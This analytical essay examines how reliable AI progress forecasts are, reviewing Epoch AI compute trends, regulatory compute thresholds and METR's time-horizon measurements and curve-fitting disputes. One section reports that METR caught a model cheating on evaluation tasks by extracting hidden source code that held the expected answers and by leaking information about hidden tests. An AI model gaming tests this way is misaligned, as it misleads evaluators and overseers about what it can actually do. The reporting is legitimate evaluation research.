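The separate trend for large-scale models did not hold, and using it made the forecast worse than using the regular models' trend. If the largest run had kept doubling every 9.9 months from the end of the large-scale trend line in early 2022, it would have reached about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 35 times as much, for Grok 4, which was released that month. The regular models' doubling time of 5.7 months, applied from the same starting point, gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of about four.

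It is harder to judge whether growth slowed in 2018, because the latest interval of 4 to 6 times a year contains both the 4.2 from the fit with a slowdown and the 5.3 from the fit without one. However, that interval covers only language models.

Much of the argument about that slowdown concerned AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, whose compute estimates have since changed. Epoch AI formerly put both above 10²³ FLOP, over ten times more than any earlier model. Its current table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰, at least 150 times lower, with no reason given for the change. Epoch AI had excluded both systems from the trend as unrepresentative, but if the new values are right, the exclusion removed a measurement error.

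The revision would also change OpenAI's headline comparison of AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero. Compute would grow only about 1,400-fold between them, doubling every 5.8 months. But ending the comparison a year earlier, at GNMT, still gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, so the fast early trend didn't depend on AlphaGo Zero alone.

The table shows what each slope implies if it continues for five years.

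| Series | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 15 well-known systems, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 205,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues: regular models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues: large-scale models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 67-fold |
| Epoch AI: notable models, 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 1,200-fold |
| Epoch AI: ten largest after 2018, without AlphaGo | 5.8 months | 1,300-fold |
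| Epoch AI: ten largest after 2018, with AlphaGo | 7.0 months | 390-fold |
| Epoch AI: notable models, 2010–2025 | 5.4 months | 2,300-fold |
| Epoch AI: five largest language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 3,100-fold |

Over five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 200 times as much as compute that doubles every six months. The later estimates for all notable models differ by a factor of two. For frontier models, two old data points still changed the five-year forecast by more than a factor of three.

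### Recent points are often guesses

Laboratories now often withhold the figures needed to measure these trends. Epoch AI's table includes only models with a compute estimate and has no entry for GPT-5, any Gemini model after 1.5 Pro, or any Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet. *Notable AI models*, a data page from Our World in Data, therefore separates compute that developers reported from compute that Epoch AI estimated.

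Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the organisation estimates missing compute figures. Where it can, Epoch counts the operations that the model's design and training data require, or multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of that speed achieved in training, typically 30% to 50%. It labels an estimate "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" if within a factor of 10 and "speculative" if within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is labelled speculative because it relies on secondhand reports.

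From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 4.2 times a year, but this rate is sensitive to errors in the compute figures. If the Grok 4 figure were wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.7 to 6.6 times a year.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves to models with known compute and reads off how much compute a given score usually takes. Using these estimates to show that compute predicts scores would be circular, and Epoch AI says to exclude them from that kind of analysis. They can also bias the compute trend, because a model that scores well due to better training methods appears to have used more compute than it did, unless the comparison models are equally efficient. Epoch AI tries to restrict the comparison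 to such models.

Withheld figures also make the latest part of the trend hard to check. If the largest run grew fivefold each year from Grok 4, it would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known run. Growth may have slowed, or developers may no longer publish enough to estimate their largest runs.

### Corrections from known limits

Some corrections come from economic limits rather than the shape of the curve. In July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) examined how long the growth that OpenAI had just reported could last. Spending that grows much faster than the economy must eventually slow. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. If compute per dollar grew by a factor of 1.35 a year, OpenAI's trend would have used up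 that entire budget in about six years. The trend broke much sooner, so the limit, though real, didn't predict when growth would slow.

Epoch AI built a similar limit into a projection in 2022. It assumed that the six-month doubling time would lengthen to roughly 20 months, the historical pace of computer hardware, over 8, 12 or 18 years, with weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. The projection for the largest model of 2025 was about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. At the start of that year the largest known model was still Gemini Ultra, which fell within the range at 5 × 10²⁵. By July Grok 4 had reached more than three times the top of the range. The assumed slowdown explains little of the error, because even in the eight-year scenario it lowers the 2025 figure by less than a third.

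According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, growth in training compute since 2018 has come mainly from larger clusters of chips, along with longer training runs and better hardware. Forecasters can use this breakdown to set more specific limits on future growth.

Training runs at the frontier have lengthened by 1.4 times a year since 2020, Epoch AI found from 38 models. This can't continue for long, because a developer that starts earlier has to use older chips and methods. For a run of length T that ends on a fixed date, the useful compute is proportional to

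T × e^(−gT)

where g is the combined growth rate of hardware and methods. The expression is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3 times a year and hardware 1.35 times for the same money. Then g = log(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 with natural logarithms, and the longest worthwhile run lasts 8.6 months. On current trends, frontier runs reach that length around May 2027.

Compute growth would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 if nothing else made up for it. Epoch AI attributes about a third of all growth since 2018 to longer runs, a larger share than the 1.4 figure implies. On that basis, growth would fall to about 2.9 times a year.

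The limit rests on other extrapolations. Its 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and training runs could reach it anytime from August 2025 to September 2029. The formula gives a limit of 5.7 months if methods improve sixfold a year, which is the upper end of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead sets the limit at a year, which moves the date to around 2029. Developers can also respond to the limit by training on more chips.

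More chips take time to build. Epoch AI estimates how long a laboratory waits for new computing power at different levels of spending:

| Main constraint | Spending | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
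| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay, so investors wait longer to see whether one expansion has paid off before they fund the next. This pushes a trillion-dollar cluster back from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch AI says the true effect could be smaller, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The delay first slows the growth of a laboratory's total stock of chips, so laboratories could keep increasing their largest training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that stock.

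Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half the rate of frontier training compute. The leading laboratories can outgrow the world's supply for now by taking a larger share of it, but they can't raise that share forever, and Epoch AI expects them to depend on total chip production within a few years. Annual investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion.

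Known construction plans suggest roughly when this will start to matter. The largest data centre, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an 8.6-month run using the whole site at 30% of peak speed would take about 10²⁸ FLOP. A run that began in November 2026 would end in July 2027, when the 5-times trend reaches 1.4 × 10²⁸, so the site could still roughly keep up with the trend. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A run of the same length there would supply 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2028, less than a third of what the trend requires. Keeping to the trend would require several linked sites, a larger site, or more efficient use of the chips.

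These corrections are better grounded than a bend fitted to the compute series, because they don't rely on its few data points and forecasters can publish them before any slowdown appears. Explanations offered after fitting a bend are much weaker. Sevilla and colleagues listed four possible causes for the slower growth of their large-scale class, including a chip shortage and secret models. Another was a cap on budgets, since OpenAI had $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. But by mid-2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing power at over $15 billion.

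Limits are a good guide to how compute growth will change, but a poor guide to when. They justify lowering the central forecast for compute from about 2027, with possible start dates for the slowdown spread over several years, but not adding a bend to the trend fitted to data up to 2026.

### How many models will exceed regulatory thresholds?

The growth rate of training compute also affects how many models regulators will have to oversee, because some laws and regulations use compute thresholds. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the Biden administration issued in its final days, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

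*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The forecast assumes that total computing power for AI will grow about 4.1 times a year and be divided among large and small models as it was from 2017 to 2023. The growth rate is a weighted average of 6.3 times a year, from historical data, and 3.4 times a year, from an analysis of chip supply, with the supply figure given three times the weight.

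Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest run grows 4.6 times a year. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 projection falls to 61 if investment stalls and few developers keep up, and rises to 528 if investment booms. The first versions of the central and high scenarios needed an implausible amount of electricity, so Epoch AI made another correction based on a known limit and reduced the investment in both.

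Epoch AI expected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, but its table lists only three up to September 2025 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4). The shortfall doesn't show that the forecast was too high, because models enter the database late and those with undisclosed compute may never enter it.

A fixed compute threshold soon stops identifying only the largest models. If the compute used in the largest run grows 5 times a year from Grok 4, the largest run at the start of 2030 will use about 7,000 times as much compute as a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If it grows 3.6 times a year, it will use about 1,500 times as much. Kumar and Manning also counted models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to date. Their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models of this kind a year from 2025 to 2028.

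## How much do corrections to benchmark measurements move the trend?

The revised AlphaGo estimates changed a compute trend without anyone training a new model. Benchmark trends can change in the same way, because each time horizon comes from a curve fitted to task results. In January 2026 METR changed its tasks, and in March it changed how it fits the curve. By June, its estimate for one model depended mainly on how METR scored cheating.

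### When a correction changes the slope

A correction that multiplies every horizon by the same factor k shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The line then reaches any given horizon earlier or later by log₂(k) doubling times. For example, in a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of human times would give averages about 25% higher. If that applied equally to tasks of every length, horizons would rise by about a third of a doubling. With a doubling time of seven months, the trend would reach every milestone about two months earlier.

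The slope changes only if the size of the correction varies with the models' release dates. A correction that halves the newest horizons and leaves the older ones unchanged flattens the trend. Many of the problems with METR's data mainly affect the newest horizons, because they are worst for the longest tasks, and only the newest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks.

### New tasks in Time Horizon 1.1

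METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 of the 155 it kept. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

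| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, hybrid series |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, none of them from before 2023. For the full period, it used a hybrid series that keeps the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and uses new ones for later models. The doubling time barely changed, but this is weak evidence that the new tasks make no difference, because the oldest models influence the slope most and their values were the same in both fits.

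From 2023 onwards, the new doubling time is a fifth shorter than the old one. The two fits used different sets of models, which could explain the gap, but a similar gap appears among the seven models for which METR lists both estimates, which suggests that the tasks caused it. A line through those models' old horizons gives a doubling time of 174 days, and a line through their new horizons gives 138 days.

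About three-quarters of that change comes from two versions of GPT-4, both released in 2023. METR cut one version's horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and the other's from 5.4 to 3.5. It also raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. So the trend is faster more because METR lowered its estimates for 2023 models than because it raised them for 2025 models.

The new software had a smaller effect. METR ran five models on the original tasks under both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with Vivaria to 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Three models that METR ran on the new tasks had almost the same horizons under both systems.

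METR had good reasons to remove faulty tasks, whatever the effect on the trend. Its case for adding tasks is weaker. The new tasks had passed its quality checks, but METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The two suites therefore measure slightly different things, and the 131-day figure doesn't show that the earlier figure of 165 days was a mistake. The new figure lies within the old confidence interval, but METR warns that this interval describes how the estimate could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have most of their tasks in common.

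The original suite already gave a doubling time of 109 days from 2024 onwards, which is about tenfold growth a year. Some readers still took the revision to mean that AI progress itself had sped up. A commentary called *METR Time Horizons* said that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and that METR's estimates of the rate of progress had risen a lot. Most of the difference between those two rates comes from starting the trend in 2024, and whether the pace really changed then is a separate question.

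### A mistake in the curve fitting

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages large parameter values. Statisticians often use such penalties to reduce overfitting. For each AI model, the software maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

where β is the steepness of the success curve and C was 10. The penalty made every curve a little too shallow.

The effect on the 50% horizon depends on how strong the model is. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near the end of the data, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a greater task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. The mistake therefore tended to raise the newest models' horizons and lower the oldest models' horizons, which made the trend too steep. According to METR, fixing it cut recent models' 50%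 horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

The correction changed the doubling time only slightly. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling about every 141 days. If the correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by the full 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time before the correction would have been 136 days.

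The correction to the steepness penalty has the clearest justification of any change to METR's measurements. METR had no good reason to push the steepness towards zero, so the penalty was wrong regardless of how it affected the trend.

### Other ways to fit the same results

METR then tested other choices that it considered about as reasonable as its own. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which was the most sensitive to these choices because it had the longest horizon at the time.

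| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The second row is surprising because crediting the model with more successes lowers its horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, yet Opus 4.6 occasionally fails them. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

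METR also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods. The plausible ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. METR compared them by cross-validation, holding out one family of similar tasks at a time. The most accurate method used the same steepness for every AI model's curve. Estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more error from noise than it removes from bias, as does adding an unnecessary bend to a short trend.

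Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with 26 AI models. Using the shared steepness gave better predictions than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. They improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time, and found that it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The accuracy comparisons don't use release dates, so they support the new curves independently of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

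Restricting the data to private tasks is harder to justify. About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so a developer could have trained on them, accidentally or otherwise. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those few, so leaving them out would probably understate its ability.

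### The dispute over 80% horizons

METR calculates its 80% horizons from the same fitted curves as its 50% horizons, and Kwa calls the 80% horizons partly an afterthought. Each curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, argued that the published 80% horizons were about ten times too long. The argument depends on what "80% success" means when tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It could mean that the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or that it completes 80% of randomly chosen tasks of that length.

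Suppose a model completes a typical one-hour task 80% of the time. If a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are much easier and a third are much harder, its success rates might be 80%, 99% and 17% respectively. It would then complete only 65% of all one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be an hour for a typical task but much shorter for a random one. The 50% horizon is the same for both, because the higher success rate on easier tasks offsets the lower rate on harder ones.

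METR published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis gave 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. According to the reanalysis, users care about random tasks, but METR was measuring typical ones.

Kwa replied that METR never calculates the average difficulty of tasks at each length. It fits the curve to all attempts at all tasks, so differences in difficulty already make the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. He thought METR's figure was closer to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR agreed and reported that his own model gave random-task horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models. He suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty.

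The critic conceded that METR's method doesn't measure typical tasks, but doubted that it matches the other definition either. METR answered the charge that it used the wrong definition, but the true 80% horizon remains very uncertain. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at about 5 minutes for random tasks. METR's estimate was 42 minutes, and the statistician's model suggested higher figures than that. The critic thought that results at 80% depend mostly on the modeller's prior assumptions.

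Changing the definition mainly shifts the trend's level, since it multiplies every model's horizon by a similar factor. According to the reanalysis, this changes forecast dates by no more than about a year. But in its own straight-line forecast, AI reaches an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and October 2030 for random ones, a difference of 20 months.

### Errors in the human times

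The horizons also depend on rough estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the longest recorded times are probably overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

METR estimated this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. The adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7.6 but makes little difference to models released before Opus 4.5, so it would flatten the trend. However, it extrapolates beyond the data, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

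ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much more sensitive. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised them by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

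ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the trend would understate progress.

Estimates of how long tasks take humans could bias the slope in either direction. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates. Kwa argues that this hardly matters for the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. But he relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that a consistent error in the times for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

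A rough calculation supports both points. Suppose METR's times are right for tasks of up to an hour but overstate the length of 12-hour tasks by a factor of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours a year later. The apparent doubling time over that year is 97 days, and correcting the error raises it to 134 days. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the same correction raises the doubling time only from 141 days to 163.

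More human timings would settle this, and METR could collect them without looking at the trend, but they are expensive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

### Too few tasks at the top of the range

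To estimate a model's time horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and its suite has few of these for Opus 4.6. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

Ordinary benchmark scores bunch together at this point, but METR's estimates become erratic because nothing in the data limits how far the curve can extend. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to eight or 20. Twenty hours is 2.5 times eight, so one task could matter far more than the regularisation mistake did. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the times for long tasks are more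 often guesses.

METR doubled the number of long tasks in January, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it attached its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but a new suite can change the trend's slope again, as version 1.1 did. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

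### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

The largest disagreement over a single data point concerns a scoring rule. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

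METR reports three estimates from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

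METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so METR didn't choose it to bring this model into line with the trend. But it may understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have completed it honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate ability, because it credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, discarding those runs also removes failures and inflates the horizon.

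METR thinks the wording of its prompts and task instructions can also affect how much models cheat, so two models of equal ability could get different horizons because one cheats more. A change in cheating rates between model generations would then change the slope of the trend.

Extending the 131-day trend from Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 25 hours by late June 2026. The standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is less than half of that, and the highest estimate is more than ten times that. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but forecasters can't cite the conclusion as evidence that the trend continued, because it relies partly on the trend.

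## Can the benchmark record tell one growth curve from another?

A forecaster who accepts all of METR's time horizons still has to choose a curve to fit to them. METR's plain trend is exponential, but other analysts have fitted curves that accelerate even on a logarithmic scale, level off at a ceiling, or reach infinity on a finite date.

### Four curves with the same past

The most thorough comparison is *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis that also disputed METR's 80% horizons. METR first estimates the horizons and then fits a trend to them, but the reanalysis estimated both together with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for models and benchmarks. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human needs, and a random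 term allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty.

Ability then follows one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, or an S-curve with a ceiling. The straight line is equivalent to METR's exponential and gives a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

The analyst scored the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Each score is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and the scores differed by about 6 points at most. That difference is spread over roughly 3,000 pairs of model and task, so the best curve gave a typical result a probability only about 0.2% higher than the worst did. The test, like other forms of cross-validation, is also a weak guide to forecasting.

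The forecasts differ far more than the fits:

| Curve for ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
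| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has linked it to AI systems able to automate coding. The dates in the table make sense only if a month means about 730 hours, counting nights and weekends. The straight line would reach a working month of 167 hours about nine months earlier. The intervals are also too narrow, as the analyst acknowledges, because the method treats the human task times as exact.

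The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of values the analyst considers plausible (the prior) and revises it using the data. When the analyst fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, the estimated date hardly moved from the prior. A forecast based on that date would therefore mostly reflect the analyst's starting assumption.

The fitted power law bends upwards, but the S-curve, which slows down, fitted the data about as well. The analyst's conclusion that the data don't support growth slower than exponential therefore holds only if power laws are the only curves considered.

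Kwa replied that the reanalysis had used only the revised task suite and so left out METR's data from 2019 to 2022. He expected most of the alternatives to fit the earlier years badly, leaving the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law as the best candidates. When the analyst added the older models, the largest gap between the scores shrank to about 3 points, so four more years of data didn't separate the curves.

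The longer record shows a kink around 2024 that none of the four smooth curves follows well. The analyst thought a straight line with a breakpoint seemed to fit METR's original chart better than a plain line, but didn't test one because the calculations take so long. This matters for the forecasts because a quadratic fitted to data with a single change of pace keeps accelerating afterwards.

### The case for a slowdown

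Ge and colleagues start from the observation that a new technique usually improves rapidly at first and then slows, tracing an S-curve. If a second technique starts improving rapidly as the first one flattens, their combined effect can look like one unbroken exponential. They think this happened with AI, with larger models and more data driving the early gains and reasoning driving later ones when those became too expensive. Developers began training models to work through problems step by step, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024.

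On this view, extending METR's trend line means betting that another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive in time. Breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, so the bet isn't foolish, but past time horizons can't show whether the next one is coming.

Their model expresses the idea as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Ge and colleagues model base capability and reasoning as S-curves in the release date, with the reasoning term set to zero for models without reasoning training. They multiply the two because reasoning is of little use without a capable base model. They estimate that base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

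The paper also proves a general result about a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Well before the first inflection, each factor grows like eˣ, so the product grows like eᵏˣ. Growth then loses roughly one factor's contribution at each inflection, and the product levels off after the last one.

The proof supports a slowdown more clearly than it explains past growth. On a log scale, an S-curve or a product of S-curves can only bend downwards, but METR's record bends upwards around 2024. The fitted model can follow that bend only because it switches reasoning on partway through, and the theorem doesn't include such a switch.

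The widely quoted inflection date of 6 June 2025 comes from the single S-curve that Ge and colleagues also fitted. The first version of their paper called continued exponential growth plausible and offered the S-curve as a competing hypothesis. The conference version, *Position*, states in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, though its abstract still gives the aim as showing how fragile such forecasts are.

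### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The single S-curve appears much more accurate than METR's exponential. Its average squared error is 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for the exponential, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

However, scoring both curves in minutes favours Ge and colleagues' S-curve, because they fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon.

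The two scales give very different weights to the models. Suppose a curve overestimates GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% and GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds by a factor of ten:

| | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 10% too high | 188 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2, ten times too high | 0.09 | 11 |

The S-curve is wrong by a large factor about every model before 2023, but this barely affects its fit when error is measured in minutes. Lee gives o1, released in December 2024, a horizon of 40 minutes. An S-curve that passes through that point and reaches half of a 200-minute ceiling in June 2025 doubles about every three months in its early part. Extended back to February 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of less than a millisecond, which is thousands of times too short.

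Fitting in logarithms makes more sense for these data because the measurement errors are proportional. METR (2026) puts its error bars at roughly a factor of two in each direction for most models, and wider for recent ones. For GPT-5, the range is about 70 to 270 minutes. Errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller, but a curve that passes within 5 minutes of the points still fits them far more closely than METR can measure them, so the difference between 5 minutes and 18 is no reason to prefer either curve.

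Another entry in the same comparison shows how much the reported error depends on the fitting method. Ge and colleagues tried a version of their two-part model in which both parts grow exponentially. If its reasoning term shrinks to almost nothing, this model becomes METR's exponential, so its best possible fit can't be worse than METR's. Yet its reported error is 2,875, more than eight times METR's. Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the results on individual tasks, which doesn't minimise errors in minutes, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

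METR considered S-curves and rejected them for now. According to METR, the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including one in the far future, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

### How the predicted ceiling fared

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original estimates as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was therefore at about 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

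Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current figures for six models released after those in the paper:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 |
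| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 |

All six models are above the ceiling. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% puts it at 5.2 hours. Five of the six models still exceed it, but only two, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, have intervals entirely above it. The interval for Opus 4.6 is only just above.

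METR published the first of these measurements, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That result alone couldn't have settled the matter, because its interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next round of measurements. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the exponential trend continued, with horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The single S-curve has therefore failed as a forecast, since a 40-hour week is 12 times its original ceiling and nearly eight times the adjusted one.

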